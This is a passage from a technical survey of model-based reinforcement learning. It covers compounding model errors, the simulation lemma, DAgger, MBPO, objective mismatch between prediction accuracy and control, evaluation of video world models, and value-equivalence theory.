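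Suppose a ball lands at 1.00 metres and the model predicts 1.01. The squared error is 0.0001, but the true and predicted distributions put all their probability on different points, so their L1 distance is 2, the maximum. If the model is off by a centimetre everywhere, the lemma's bound is 20,000, even though the return cannot exceed 100.

Squared error is a sensible loss when nearby states have similar values. Jiang's condition is that, for some constant $L$ and all states $s$ and $\tilde s$,

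$$|\hat V(s)-\hat V(\tilde s)|\le L\,\|s-\tilde s\|.$$

If the environment is also deterministic, with next state $f^*(s,a)$, the inner sum in the lemma is $\hat V(f^*(s,a))-\hat V(f(s,a))$, which is at most $L$ times the distance between the two states. With $L=1$ and a discount factor of 0.99, an average distance of 0.01 now produces a value error of at most 0.99. For stochastic dynamics, the corresponding error measure is the Wasserstein distance, which is the minimum average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other.

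Linear control problems with quadratic costs are a favourable case because their value functions are quadratic, and minimising squared error is the same as maximising likelihood under Gaussian noise of known variance. The value function is not quadratic at the edge of a ditch, where a centimetre separates a good landing from a bad one.

### When the dynamics stretch distances

The constant $L$ can hide a great deal of compounding. Suppose that in the environment, two states under the same action end up at most $K$ times as far apart as they began, and that the model's one-step error is at most $\epsilon$ everywhere. Let $e_t$ be the distance between the predicted and real states after $t$ steps. The next step multiplies the old distance by at most $K$ and adds a new error:

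$$e_{t+1}\le K e_t+\epsilon,\qquad\text{so}\qquad e_t\le\epsilon\,\frac{K^t-1}{K-1}\quad(K\ne1).$$

The table starts from a one-step error of 0.01.

| Stretch per step | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.099 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

A one-step error that is harmless in a system that settles down can be disastrous in one that amplifies small differences. In a bounded space, the distance between the predicted and true states stops growing once the prediction is no better than a guess. The value function's Lipschitz constant $L$ also depends on how much the system amplifies differences. If rewards change by at most 1 per unit of distance and the model stretches distances by at most $K$ per step under the policy, then $L$ is at most $1/(1-\gamma K)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, this bound is about 9 for $K=0.9$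 and 100 for $K=1$. For $K=1.1$, the sum used to derive it diverges, so it gives no finite bound.

The recursion also assumes that the error is at most $\epsilon$ at the model's own predicted states. The training data contain only real states, so ordinary training does not ensure this.

### Likelihood under misspecification

Training with likelihood instead of squared error does not stop errors from compounding when the model class is misspecified. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves this for imitation learning and for sequence models, which predict each token of a text from the tokens before it. A rollout under a fixed policy has the same structure, since each predicted state depends on the one before, but the paper does not cover planning with a learned model.

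The squared Hellinger distance, $\int(\sqrt P-\sqrt Q)^2$, measures the error over whole sequences. When the model class contains the true model, the error of maximum likelihood shrinks with more data at a rate that does not depend on the sequence length $H$. When it doesn't, some classes contain a model with an error of at most $\epsilon^2$, yet maximum likelihood selects one whose error grows in proportion to $\epsilon^2H$ until it reaches a constant. Because of this learning bias, if $\epsilon^2$ is 0.001, the guarantee becomes worthless for sequences of around a thousand steps. In the worst case, where models can give almost no probability to events that do happen, maximum likelihood may learn nothing useful.

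The data contain enough information to avoid this. The $\rho$-estimator stays within a constant factor of the best model at any length, but it requires a min-max optimisation that is impractical for large models. Any method that minimises a sum of per-step losses has a worst-case factor of at least order $H$. For a simple class of linear sequence models, Rohatgi and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can make the factor grow more slowly than polynomially in $H$. When there are only two possible tokens, more computation can divide the factor by any chosen constant.

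### Collecting data where the policy goes

The simulation lemma averages the model's error over the states that the policy really visits, which suggests collecting data there. Ross and Bagnell adapted an algorithm from imitation learning, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), to do this:

1. Plan with the current model to get a policy.
2. Draw half of a new batch of transitions from a fixed exploration distribution and half from running that policy.
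3. Add the batch to all earlier data and refit the model.
4. Repeat for $N$ rounds, then keep the best policy found or a random mixture of them all.

Their guarantee, again in terms of expected discounted cost $J$, is

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi')+\bar\epsilon_{\mathrm{oc}}+c^{\pi'}H\big[\bar\epsilon_{\mathrm{mdl}}+\bar\epsilon_{\mathrm{rgt}}\big].$$

$H$ is the scaling factor from the earlier bound, $\gamma C_{\mathrm{rng}}/(1-\gamma)^2$, rather than a sequence length. The planner's suboptimality and the best model's error are as before, but measured over all the rounds. The regret, $\bar\epsilon_{\mathrm{rgt}}$, is the average extra error of the models the learner used, and it must go to zero as the number of rounds grows.

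The guarantee holds for a misspecified class if the exploration distribution covers a good policy $\pi'$, the planner does well on average, and some model in the class predicts the combined data well. The basic version also assumes infinitely many samples per round, though Ross and Bagnell show how to add a term for finite data. With a discount factor of 0.99 and costs between 0 and 1, $H$ is 9,900, so even a best-in-class error of 0.001 adds at least 9.9 to the bound.

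The guarantee does not cover the last policy unless the distributions of visited states converge. For instance, the courier whose model uses one shared slip probability keeps switching between its two routes even if half its data always come from the path, so its latest plan may be the wrong one.

Ross and Bagnell tested DAgger on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls. In one hovering task, the controls took effect one step late, which no model in their linear class could represent. DAgger learned to hover with all three exploration distributions they tried, while fitting the model once to a fixed data set worked well with only one of them. DAgger also eventually outperformed the expert controller that had supplied some of the exploration data. A related method that used expert data only in the first round stopped improving after some early gains, which Ross and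 Bagnell attribute to a lack of exploration data.

Imitation learning has the same need for interaction. In *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) study a learner that can't reproduce its expert's behaviour everywhere and so must make some mistakes. They argue that only interaction can reveal which mistakes compound. They also find that practising only from the expert's states can be wasteful, because the learner may be unable to reach those states or to continue from them as the expert would. The learner does better when its starting states also cover the states that the best policy it can represent would visit. By analogy, an exploration distribution taken from an expert may be a poor choice for a planner whose model can't support the expert's manoeuvres.

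### Training on the model's own predictions

New real data still don't include the impossible states that a flawed model produces during a rollout. *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2016) illustrates the problem with a small video game called Shooter, in which a spaceship fires bullets at three targets. Each bullet deducts 1 point, and a hit earns 10, or 20 if it lands in the column of the target's moving bullseye. The model predicts each pixel from the current image alone, so it can't predict which way a bullseye in the centre will move. It can predict everything else perfectly.

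The wrong bullseye produces an image unlike any in the training data, and the model's prediction from that image contains more errors. The agent could still score by hitting the targets, but after a few steps the targets themselves disintegrate. The model is then useless for planning, although its one-step error is the lowest possible. The class also contains a model that makes the same errors on real images but gives sensible predictions from the faulty ones. One-step training can't distinguish the two models, because the faulty images never occur in the data.

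Talvitie's remedy, first published in 2014 as Hallucinated Replay, adds the model's predicted images to its training data. The agent starts the game and the model in the same state and runs the same actions in both. At each step, it stores a training example whose input is the model's predicted image and whose target is the game's real next image. This teaches the model to return to the real trajectory after a mistake.

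Talvitie proves that, in a deterministic environment and for rollouts whose actions do not depend on the state, the error on these examples bounds the value error at least as tightly as the one-step error does. The new bound allows for a rollout to recover after a mistake, whereas the one-step bound assumes that every mistake ruins the rest of the rollout.

In the experiment, the agent chose each action after 50 random rollouts of 15 steps. When the bullseyes moved, Talvitie's method, which trains the model on its own predictions, led to a good policy, while two versions of DAgger that trained on real inputs failed. When the bullseyes were fixed, the model class contained a perfect model, and the better of the two DAgger versions outperformed Talvitie's method.

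The restriction to deterministic environments matters because the method can penalise a perfect model in a stochastic one. Suppose a fair coin is flipped once and then stays as it landed. A perfect model may sample tails when the real coin shows heads. It then correctly predicts that tails will stay tails, but the training target is heads, so the prediction is counted as an error. Talvitie points out that the same objection applies to any method that compares sampled rollouts with real ones.

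Training can also become unstable. If a predicted image is missing targets that are in the real next image, the model learns that targets can appear from nowhere, and its next rollouts are worse. In Shooter, this feedback made performance collapse with 15-step training rollouts, even though the model class contained a perfect model. Talvitie's theoretical solution is to fit a separate model for each step of the rollout. Shorter training rollouts also worked better in the experiment, but there is no principled way to choose their length.

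### Losses over several steps

A loss can cover several steps without exposing the model to its own errors. *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (Brunzema, Hose and Trimpe, 2026) compares training losses for networks that represent uncertainty only in their final layer. One loss scores a whole trajectory but gives the model the true state at every step, a practice called teacher forcing. This makes the loss a sum of one-step losses. If the earlier layers are fixed and the regularisation is scaled to match, it has the same minimisers as one-step training, so any gain has to come from learning different features.

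Their autoregressive loss feeds each prediction into the next and scores the resulting trajectory, so it penalises compounding errors. They also replace the log-likelihood with the continuous ranked probability score, which penalises large errors roughly in proportion to their size rather than their square. This keeps training numerically stable over long rollouts, where log-likelihood can produce gradients orders of magnitude larger. On 18 dynamical systems, they report better long-range predictions than with one-step likelihood training. They also tested the losses on data from an unstable real robot.

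These results concern prediction rather than return. The method also rolls out the model's average prediction at each step, because the exact distribution over several steps is intractable. For Talvitie's coin, that average would be halfway between heads and tails, a state that never occurs. Jiang also gives counterexamples to a loss that scores only the predicted rewards along a rollout.

### Short rollouts from real states

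An agent can also avoid long rollouts. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), which picks states at random from the real data and runs the current policy in the model for only $k$ steps from each. A model-free algorithm then trains the policy on many of these short rollouts instead of a few long ones. Prediction errors can therefore build up over only $k$ steps, however long the task is.

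Their analysis weighs two errors, both in total variation. Let $\epsilon_\pi$ be the largest difference between the current policy and the one that collected the data, and $\epsilon_m$ the model's error on the current policy's states. The real return can then fall short of the return in the branched rollouts by at most an amount that simplifies to

$$\frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left[\frac{\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}+k\,\epsilon_m\right].$$

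As $k$ grows, the first term falls because longer branches depend less on the old policy's behaviour, while the second rises because each extra step adds model error. Adding a step to a branch of length $k$ lowers the bound only if $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi>\epsilon_m$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon_\pi=0.1$, the best length is 69 steps for $\epsilon_m=0.05$, 11 steps for $\epsilon_m=0.09$, and zero for $\epsilon_m\geq 0.1$.

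Janner and colleagues first derived a more pessimistic version of the bound that uses only the model's error on the old policy's states and adds $2\epsilon_\pi$ for the change of policy. Up to a common factor, each extra model step raises this version by at least $2\epsilon_\pi$ and lowers it by at most $\epsilon_\pi$, so it is always smallest when the model isn't used. To see whether this was realistic, they trained models on one policy's data and measured the models' error on later policies. The error grew as the policies diverged, but more slowly when the model had more training data. They justify using the model by this measurement rather than by the theory alone. The less pessimistic bound is still too loose to estimate actual losses. With a model error of 0.05 and rewards up to 1, its smallest value is about 1,690, although the return can't exceed 100.

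On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, but single-step rollouts provided much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were accurate enough to use but gave worse results than shorter ones, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. The policy's returns in the model correlated closely with its real returns, so it did not seem to be exploiting the model's errors.

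Short rollouts limit how often errors compound, but they do not correct them. The courier's single slip probability is wrong from the first step, so even one-step rollouts would reproduce the error. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) extends MBPO by estimating where the model is reliable and adapting the rollouts accordingly. Such estimates can miss errors caused by too small a model class, a problem Abbas and colleagues warn about with ensembles.

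## Does better prediction mean better control?

The simulation lemma gives a useful guarantee only when a model's one-step error is very small. For less accurate models, theory doesn't establish whether the more accurate of two models is also better for planning. Lambert and colleagues tested this in the paper that introduced the term "objective mismatch".

### Likelihood and reward in 3,400 models

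The researchers trained 1,000 models of cart-pole and 2,400 of half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with PETS, an existing method whose neural networks predict a probability distribution over the next state. At every step, PETS simulates many action sequences in the model, searches for the one with the highest predicted reward and carries out its first action. The researchers compared each model's average reward over ten trials with the likelihood the model assigned to three kinds of data: expert runs, data PETS had collected, and transitions spread over the whole space of states and actions.

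On expert data, higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward, though with a lot of scatter. The trend weakened as the data sets covered more of the space, and the widest showed no clear relationship.

Lambert and colleagues argue that the correlation between likelihood and reward would be perfect if the assumptions behind model-based reinforcement learning fully held. That standard seems too strict. In one of their cart-pole learning curves, the reward reached its maximum of 180 well before the likelihood stopped improving. Gains in likelihood after that point weaken the correlation without making control worse. The result on the widest data is also partly due to coverage, because those data overlap little with what PETS collected and so mostly test the models in states that a good controller seldom reaches.

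The training curves are stronger evidence that better prediction doesn't always mean better control. For cart-pole, the researchers trained 50 models of each type on data from the whole space and ran the controller again after every pass through the data. With probabilistic networks, the reward peaked and then fell, while the validation loss was still slowly improving after 500 passes. Choosing the model with the lowest validation loss would therefore have produced a worse controller. However, the loss on PETS's own data began to rise before the reward fell, which gave some warning. Likelihood also tracked reward slightly better when the researchers computed it on whole trajectories instead of shuffled transitions, where one outlier can dominate a small batch.

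### A worse controller with a higher likelihood

Lambert and colleagues also tried to reduce the reward obtained with a cart-pole model without lowering the model's likelihood. They searched only over the weights of the output layer, about 1% of the parameters, with a large penalty for any fall in validation likelihood. The reward dropped from 176 to 98, and the likelihood rose slightly. In the example they plot, the original and altered models led to similar planned controls except around step 25.

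So a high likelihood, even on data from the controller's own runs, doesn't guarantee a high reward. The researchers searched for such a bad model, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would find one. But they also found ordinarily trained models with similar likelihoods and very different rewards, and their plots of the planned actions showed no obvious reason for the difference.

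Their proposed remedy multiplies each training example's loss by a weight that falls with its distance $d^*$ from the optimal trajectory:

$$\omega = c\,e^{-d^*}.$$

On cart-pole, this improved performance when there were few training points, but results became more variable with larger data sets. Training only on points very close to the optimal trajectory made the controller worse, because its randomised search strays into states where the model is unreliable. The larger problem is that the method needs the optimal trajectory in advance, and a designer who has it hardly needs the model for that task. Weighting by reward would remove this requirement, but training would then favour states near the goal over the states that lead there.

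The results from two simulated tasks refute the idea that better likelihood always means better control, because a single counterexample is enough. They can't show how common or severe the problem is elsewhere. The training-curve and fine-tuning experiments used only cart-pole, and every model in the study used the same kind of planner. Lambert and colleagues call for tests with other algorithms, including MBPO.

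### Planners favour overestimated plans

Like the courier choosing among fifty routes, a planner that compares many plans tends to pick one whose value the model overestimates.

Suppose 100 plans all have a true value of 0, and the model's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but if the planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, that estimate will exceed the plan's true value by about 2.5 on average. The average excess is about 1.5 with 10 plans and about 3.9 with 10,000.

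In that example, the planner loses nothing by its choice, because every plan is equally good. If the true values also vary, with a standard deviation of 1, the chosen plan looks worth about 3.5 but is really worth about 1.8. The best plan is worth 2.5 and a random one is worth 0, so planning with the flawed model still helps.

A wider search becomes harmful when the model's errors are concentrated on bad plans. Suppose the robot has one familiar plan, worth 1, and the model predicts its value exactly. All the other plans are unfamiliar and worth 0, and the model's errors on them are the same as before.

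| Unfamiliar plans | Average predicted value of the chosen plan | Average true value of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 1.59 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.00 |

As the robot considers more plans, the model predicts a better result for the plan it chooses, but the actual result gets worse. The model's validation error stays at zero if all the validation data come from the familiar plan.

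Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, propose measuring this effect directly, as the difference between predicted and real value for plans or policies that an optimiser has chosen using the model. They call this difference the exploitability gap, and it is 2.5 in the example with 100 equal plans. Among roughly forty recent papers whose models are meant to support decisions, they found essentially none that reported it, though they counted from their own summary tables and did not audit every appendix. The effect is not inevitable, since MBPO showed little sign of it.

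### Judging video models by their looks

In robotics, "world model" now often means a network that generates video of what will happen next. Yu and colleagues argue that researchers who judge these models by the quality of their video are facing objective mismatch again but not using the tools earlier work developed for it. Their main evidence comes from two benchmarks.

*WorldArena* (Shang, Li et al., 2026) scored 14 models on 16 measures of video quality and averaged the results. The average correlated strongly with human judgments of the videos (0.825), but less with the success of robot policies trained on the generated data (0.600), and only at 0.360 with success when the model itself planned the robot's actions.

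The last two figures are uncertain because the published results for these uses cover only six models and two tasks, adjusting a bottle and clicking a bell. With six models, a 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.360 runs from about −0.64 to 0.91. All six models also performed poorly when used for planning, with average success over the two tasks ranging from 10.5% to 20.5%, compared with 71.5% for an ordinary robot policy trained on real data.

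This result also differs from Lambert and colleagues' experiment because most of the 16 video measures, unlike likelihood, do not measure how well a model predicts. They cover qualities such as sharpness, attractive lighting and the amount of movement. Only about four compare the video with a recording of what really happened, so a video can score well on the others while showing the wrong future. One of the four, trajectory accuracy, measures how closely the robot arm's path matches the real one. Its correlation, calculated from the published tables, is about 0.7 with success from generated training data and 0.2 with planning success. With six models, this is at most a hint that accurate prediction helps more with generating training data than with planning.

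The gap between appearance and accuracy is clearer for individual models. Google's Veo 3.1 had the highest score for realistic interaction, 0.79 from an automated judge of the video, but its trajectory accuracy was 0.12. CtrlWorld, a model built for robots, scored 0.62 for realistic interaction and 0.48 for trajectory accuracy. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Veo, since Shang and colleagues used their robot data to further train only the models with available training code. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) again found that specialised models such as CtrlWorld had more than three times the trajectory accuracy of Veo 3.1 and another commercial model. It also found only a weak association between task success in a simulator and on a real robot.

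The other benchmark, *RoboWM-Bench* (2026), turns generated videos into robot actions and runs them in a physics simulator. Actions from some plausible-looking videos failed because the model had predicted a contact incorrectly or distorted the robot arm. Yu and colleagues cite the benchmark as showing that video quality does not reliably predict whether the actions will work, but *RoboWM-Bench* itself concludes only that the two are "not always aligned". Failures can also come from the separate network that infers actions from the video, although the benchmark includes checks on that step.

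### Realistic people as training partners

A model of human behaviour can also be part of a robot's simulated environment. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) built eight models of motorway drivers and six of a person handing over an object. They trained robot policies against each model, then tested every policy against separately fitted versions of all the models for that task. They also used similarity measures to score how closely each model's behaviour matched human data, and examined how good a training partner they would have chosen using each measure.

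No measure worked reliably. One compares the distributions of simple features, such as speed and acceleration, and averages the results. It selected the best training partner in driving but the worst in the handover task. Fréchet distance, a standard measure of how far generated data are from real data, selected the worst handover model in all 14 configurations the researchers tried.

Driving policies performed best when trained with a simple neural network whose simulated drivers crashed in 63% of runs. Drivers simulated by three rule-based models crashed in 0.06% of runs or fewer, but policies trained with them often did badly against the less predictable drivers. Jiang and colleagues suggest that training with difficult drivers makes a policy more robust, as long as the drivers' behaviour has some structure. Drivers simulated by two models that accelerated at random crashed in more than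 90% of runs, and policies trained with them did poorly.

Even a good model of the test partner was not always the best one to train with. Against drivers that followed one standard rule-based model, the policy trained with that model earned 26.9 on average, less than the policies trained with each of five other models. With unlimited training, no policy could beat the one optimised for exactly the drivers in the test. The shortfall must therefore come from limited training, or from differences between the training and test versions of the model, which the researchers fitted to separate data. The result concerns which experience helps a learner most, and does not show that a planner would do better with a less accurate model.

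### When prediction and control improve together

The clearest positive evidence comes from *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which tested video models inside a working agent. The agent proposes several plans, generates a video of each one's outcome, carries out the plan that looks best and repeats the process. The researchers started with existing video generators, trained mainly on web videos, and trained them further on recorded actions and the views that followed, from scenes not used in the tests.

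| Task (% success) | No video model | SVD, as released | SVD, further trained | Wan2.1, as released | Wan2.1, further trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a partly hidden object | 50.3 | 57.7 | 61.0 | 58.3 | 62.6 |
| Finding the place shown in a picture | 35.4 | 40.3 | 43.1 | 38.2 | 45.1 |

On the recognition task, increasing this training data from 400 examples to 80,000 raised SVD's success rate from 56.8% to 61.0% and Wan2.1's from 60.3% to 63.3%.

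Zhang and colleagues conclude that controllability matters more than visual quality. They measure visual quality with networks trained to match human taste, and controllability by how closely the predicted view resembles the real view after the same action. Controllability is therefore a form of predictive accuracy, and it rose with task success. This result supports judging models by how well they predict the effects of the agent's own actions rather than by how good their images look. However, the highest success on the recognition task, 64.8%, came from Runway Gen4, a commercial model controlled only by text prompts and given no further training.

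The gains were small when a robot arm had to handle objects. The agent succeeded in 44.5% of attempts without a video model and 46.5% with the best further-trained model, a difference of four successes in 200 attempts. With a weaker robot policy, the same model raised success from 24.0% to 44.7%, so the benefit also depends on how much the original policy can be improved. *RoboWM-Bench* likewise reports that performance on robot tasks improved substantially after further training on 50 demonstrations per task.

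A model's predictions can also become more useful when its training data include failures. Shang and colleagues found that two video models overstated the success of the robot policies they were used to evaluate, perhaps because the models had learned too much from successful runs. *ProWorld* (2026) compares predicted and real success rates for 12 combinations of policy and task. Adding failures to the training data raised the correlation between the two rates only from 0.93 to 0.95, but it reduced the overestimation of bad policies. On the fitted line, the predicted success rate of a policy that never succeeds fell from about 18% to 11%. CtrlWorld's correlation in the same test was only 0.33, although it had tracked the simulator's results closely in Shang and colleagues' test. A model that is useful for one set of policies and tasks may therefore be less useful for another. Ranking a fixed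 set of policies is also easier than improving a policy, because an optimiser can move the policy into situations that the fixed set never reached.

More planning also helped in Zhang and colleagues' recognition task. When the average number of simulated futures per episode rose from 3 to 11, success with the further-trained SVD rose from 53.4% to 61.0%. More planning had the opposite effect in the case of one familiar plan and many unfamiliar alternatives. A likely reason for the difference is that a separate policy proposed the candidate plans in the recognition task, so the agent compared a few sensible options instead of searching freely for plans that the video model overestimated.

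## What does a model have to get right for planning?

A value-based planner uses its model only to compute Bellman updates. If two models give the same updates for every policy and value function the planner tries, it will choose the same actions with either model, however much their predictions differ. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) call such models value equivalent in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

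### Matching updates instead of states

Choose a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set $\mathcal{V}$ of functions that assign a number to every state. A model is value equivalent to the environment for these two sets if

$$\hat{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v=\mathcal{T}_\pi v\quad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi\text{ and every }v\in\mathcal{V},$$

where $\hat{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$ is the Bellman update computed with the model and $\mathcal{T}_\pi$ is the update computed with the environment. Let $\mathcal{C}(\Pi,\mathcal{V})$ be the set of all models in the class $\mathcal{C}$ that meet this condition.

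Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal chance. Without rewards or discounting, the update is the average value of the next state. If A is worth 1 and B is worth 3, the true update is 2. A model that always predicts a third state, C, worth 2, gives the same update. Under the simulation lemma, this model would still count as the worst possible, because the real and predicted distributions do not overlap. The lemma does not account for errors that cancel in the update, as they do here.

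Now suppose B's value rises to 7, perhaps because the agent has found a better policy from there. The true update becomes 4, but the model's update is still 2.

For the original values, a model is equivalent if it gives A and B the same probability, from 0 to 1/2, and gives C the rest. If $\mathcal{V}$ also contains the new values, A and B must each have probability exactly 1/2, so only the true distribution is equivalent.

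Each policy added to $\Pi$ or function added to $\mathcal{V}$ is another condition the model must satisfy, so it can remove models from $\mathcal{C}(\Pi,\mathcal{V})$ but never add any. The true environment always stays if the model class contains it. The update depends linearly on the next state's value, so adding a weighted sum of functions already in $\mathcal{V}$ removes no models. (If the model also learns the rewards, the weights must sum to 1.) Adding a policy that only mixes the actions of policies already in $\Pi$ removes none either. It is therefore enough for $\Pi$ to contain, for each action, the policy that always takes it. If, in addition, every function of the state is a weighted sum of functions in $\mathcal{V}$, only the true environment can remain.

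Four Rooms, a small grid world that Grimm and colleagues used, has 68 states and 4 actions, so its model has 18,224 free transition probabilities. Once $\Pi$ covers all four actions, each new function adds 272 equations, one for each state-action pair. If the rewards are known, 67 well-chosen functions therefore determine the whole model.

If the class is misspecified, no model in it can match the updates for every policy and function. But if $\Pi$ and $\mathcal{V}$ are smaller sets, $\mathcal{C}(\Pi,\mathcal{V})$ may still contain a model that is perfect for a planner that uses only those policies and functions.

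### A useful model with the lowest possible likelihood

Maximum likelihood can fail to find such a model. Grimm and colleagues give an example with three states, in which entering state 1 gives a reward of 1 and states 2 and 3 always lead back to state 1. The agent has a choice only in state 1, between actions a and b. The model class has one parameter per action, the probability of moving to state 2, and splits the remaining probability equally between states 1 and 3. The values below assume that the agent starts in state 1 and always takes the same action, with a discount factor of 0.9.

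| | Chances of states 1, 2 and 3 after a | Chances after b | Value of a | Value of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 7.06 | 6.10 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 5.71 | 6.10 |
| Value equivalence | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 6.55 | 6.10 |

States 2 and 3 are worth the same, so only the chance of returning to state 1 matters. Maximum likelihood gets the chance of state 2 right, but this forces the chance of state 1 down to 0.3, and the planner wrongly chooses b. The value-equivalent fit minimises the error in the updates for a function that is 1 in state 1 and 0 elsewhere. The model class limits the chance of state 1 to 0.5 rather than the true 0.6, but 0.5 is close enough for the planner to choose a.

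This second model gives zero probability to state 2, even though action a leads there 40% of the time. Its expected log-likelihood is therefore minus infinity, and no model in the class scores lower. The loss from using maximum likelihood here is entirely learning bias.

### Matching several steps at once

A model can be wrong about single steps but right over longer stretches. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, define order-$k$ value equivalence by applying the update $k$ times in a row:

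$$\mathcal{C}^k(\Pi,\mathcal{V})=\{\hat m\in\mathcal{C}:\ \hat{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^k v=\mathcal{T}_\pi^k v\ \text{ for every }\pi\in\Pi,\ v\in\mathcal{V}\}.$$

As $k$ grows, repeated updates converge to the policy's value function from any starting function, so $\mathcal{V}$ no longer matters. This limit is proper value equivalence, which requires only that each policy in $\Pi$ has the same value function in the model as in the environment:

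$$\mathcal{C}^\infty(\Pi)=\{\hat m\in\mathcal{C}:\ \hat V^\pi=V^\pi\ \text{ for every }\pi\in\Pi\}.$$

Checking this takes one update per policy, not infinitely many. The model meets the condition if its update for each policy leaves that policy's true value function unchanged.

Such a model can be wrong about every transition. For example, an environment might have two states and one action, which always moves the agent to the other state. The reward is 1 for leaving state 1 and 0 for leaving state 2. In the model, the agent never moves, and the reward for each step is 0.526 in state 1 and 0.474 in state 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the environment and the model agree over two steps. Two steps from state 1 are worth 1 and end in state 1, while two steps from state 2 are worth 0.9 and end in state 2. The model is therefore equivalent at order 2, and it gives both states their true long-run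 values, 5.26 and 4.74.

If the environment's update maps every function in $\mathcal{V}$ to a function in $\mathcal{V}$, and $k$ divides $K$, then every order-$k$ model is also an order-$K$ model. This is because $K$ updates consist of blocks of $k$ updates, and each block starts from a function in $\mathcal{V}$. The motionless model is therefore also equivalent at orders 4 and 6, but not at order 3, because after three steps the real agent is in the other state. Under the same condition on $\mathcal{V}$, models of every order are also properly equivalent.

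Only the true environment satisfies ordinary value equivalence once $\Pi$ and $\mathcal{V}$ are large enough, whereas many models usually satisfy proper value equivalence, even when $\Pi$ contains every policy. Grimm and colleagues checked this in a 104-state version of Four Rooms by training 120 randomly initialised models for each of several orders. The trained models differed more from one another at higher orders.

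### Which policies must the model cover?

If a model is properly value equivalent for all deterministic policies, any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment. The proof is by contradiction. Every MDP has a deterministic optimal policy. Suppose the model's best deterministic policy were worse in the environment than the environment's own best one. Both policies have the same values in the model as in the environment, so the environment's best policy would also be better in the model, and the model's best policy would not be optimal there.

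The model doesn't also need to be right about stochastic policies, and requiring it to be can rule out models that would have produced optimal plans. But leaving out even one deterministic policy can be a mistake, because it may be the only optimal one. Suppose the courier's model has to be right only about "always take the ice". Its chance of slipping on the path could then be 0.9 instead of the true 0.1, which would lower the path's value from 7.91 to 4.21. The ice is worth 5, so the planner would send the robot over the ice.

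Grimm and colleagues conclude that, without further information about the environment or the agent, this is the largest set of value-equivalent models that guarantees optimal planning. Some models outside the set also produce optimal plans. For example, the robot that must pass through ten rooms might have a model that has the correct rule for the doors but leaves the wall display stuck on its first pattern. A planner using this model always picks the right door. But a policy that picks the right door only while the display shows its first pattern passes all ten rooms in the model and fails in the second room in reality, so the model is not equivalent for every deterministic policy.

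The same example also limits their result that proper value equivalence lets a model ignore irrelevant features, such as an image's background. The result holds only if no policy in $\Pi$ has a value that depends on those features, but a set containing all deterministic policies will usually include some that react to the background.

### When the updates are only roughly right

Real learners rarely match any update exactly. In 2022, Grimm, Barreto and Singh, in *Approximate Value Equivalence*, allowed an error of up to $\epsilon$ in every state:

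$$\|\hat{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^k v-\mathcal{T}_\pi^k v\|_\infty\le\epsilon\quad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi,\ v\in\mathcal{V}.$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains the value functions of the policies in $\Pi$, the model's values for those policies are off by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma^k)$. In practice the agent has only estimates of value functions. Suppose each estimate is within $\delta$ of the truth, and the model's updates are within $\epsilon$ for all policies and all of these estimates. A policy $\hat\pi$ that is optimal in the model then satisfies

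$$\|V^*-V^{\hat\pi}\|_\infty\le\frac{2(\epsilon+2\gamma^k\delta)}{1-\gamma^k},$$

where $V^*$ is the optimal value function. With $\gamma=0.99$, $k=1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the loss is at most 2 if the estimates are exact and about 6 if they are off by 0.01. A higher order seems to help, since at $k=10$ the same $\epsilon$ and exact estimates give a bound of only 0.21. But a one-step error of 0.01 can build up to 0.096 over ten steps, and with that $\epsilon$ the bound is 2 again.

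A more general bound covers any set of functions, as long as $\Pi$ contains all policies:

$$\|V^*-V^{\hat\pi}\|_\infty\le\frac{2}{1-\gamma^k}\,\min_{c\ge1}\left[c\,\epsilon+2\gamma^k\beta_c\right].$$

Here $\beta_c$ measures how well $\mathcal{V}$ represents the environment's value functions. It is the largest distance, across all policies, between a policy's value function and the closest weighted sum of functions in $\mathcal{V}$. The weights must sum to 1, and their absolute values must sum to at most $c$. A higher $c$ allows more extreme weights, which can bring the sums closer to the value functions but also magnify the model's errors.

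The bound shows a trade-off for models of limited capacity. A small $\mathcal{V}$ is easier to match, so $\epsilon$ is lower, but it represents the value functions less well, so $\beta_c$ is higher. The bound is weak as a numerical guarantee. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $k=1$, a $\beta_c$ of 1 makes the bound at least 396, although no policy can lose more than 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

### Experiments with limited models

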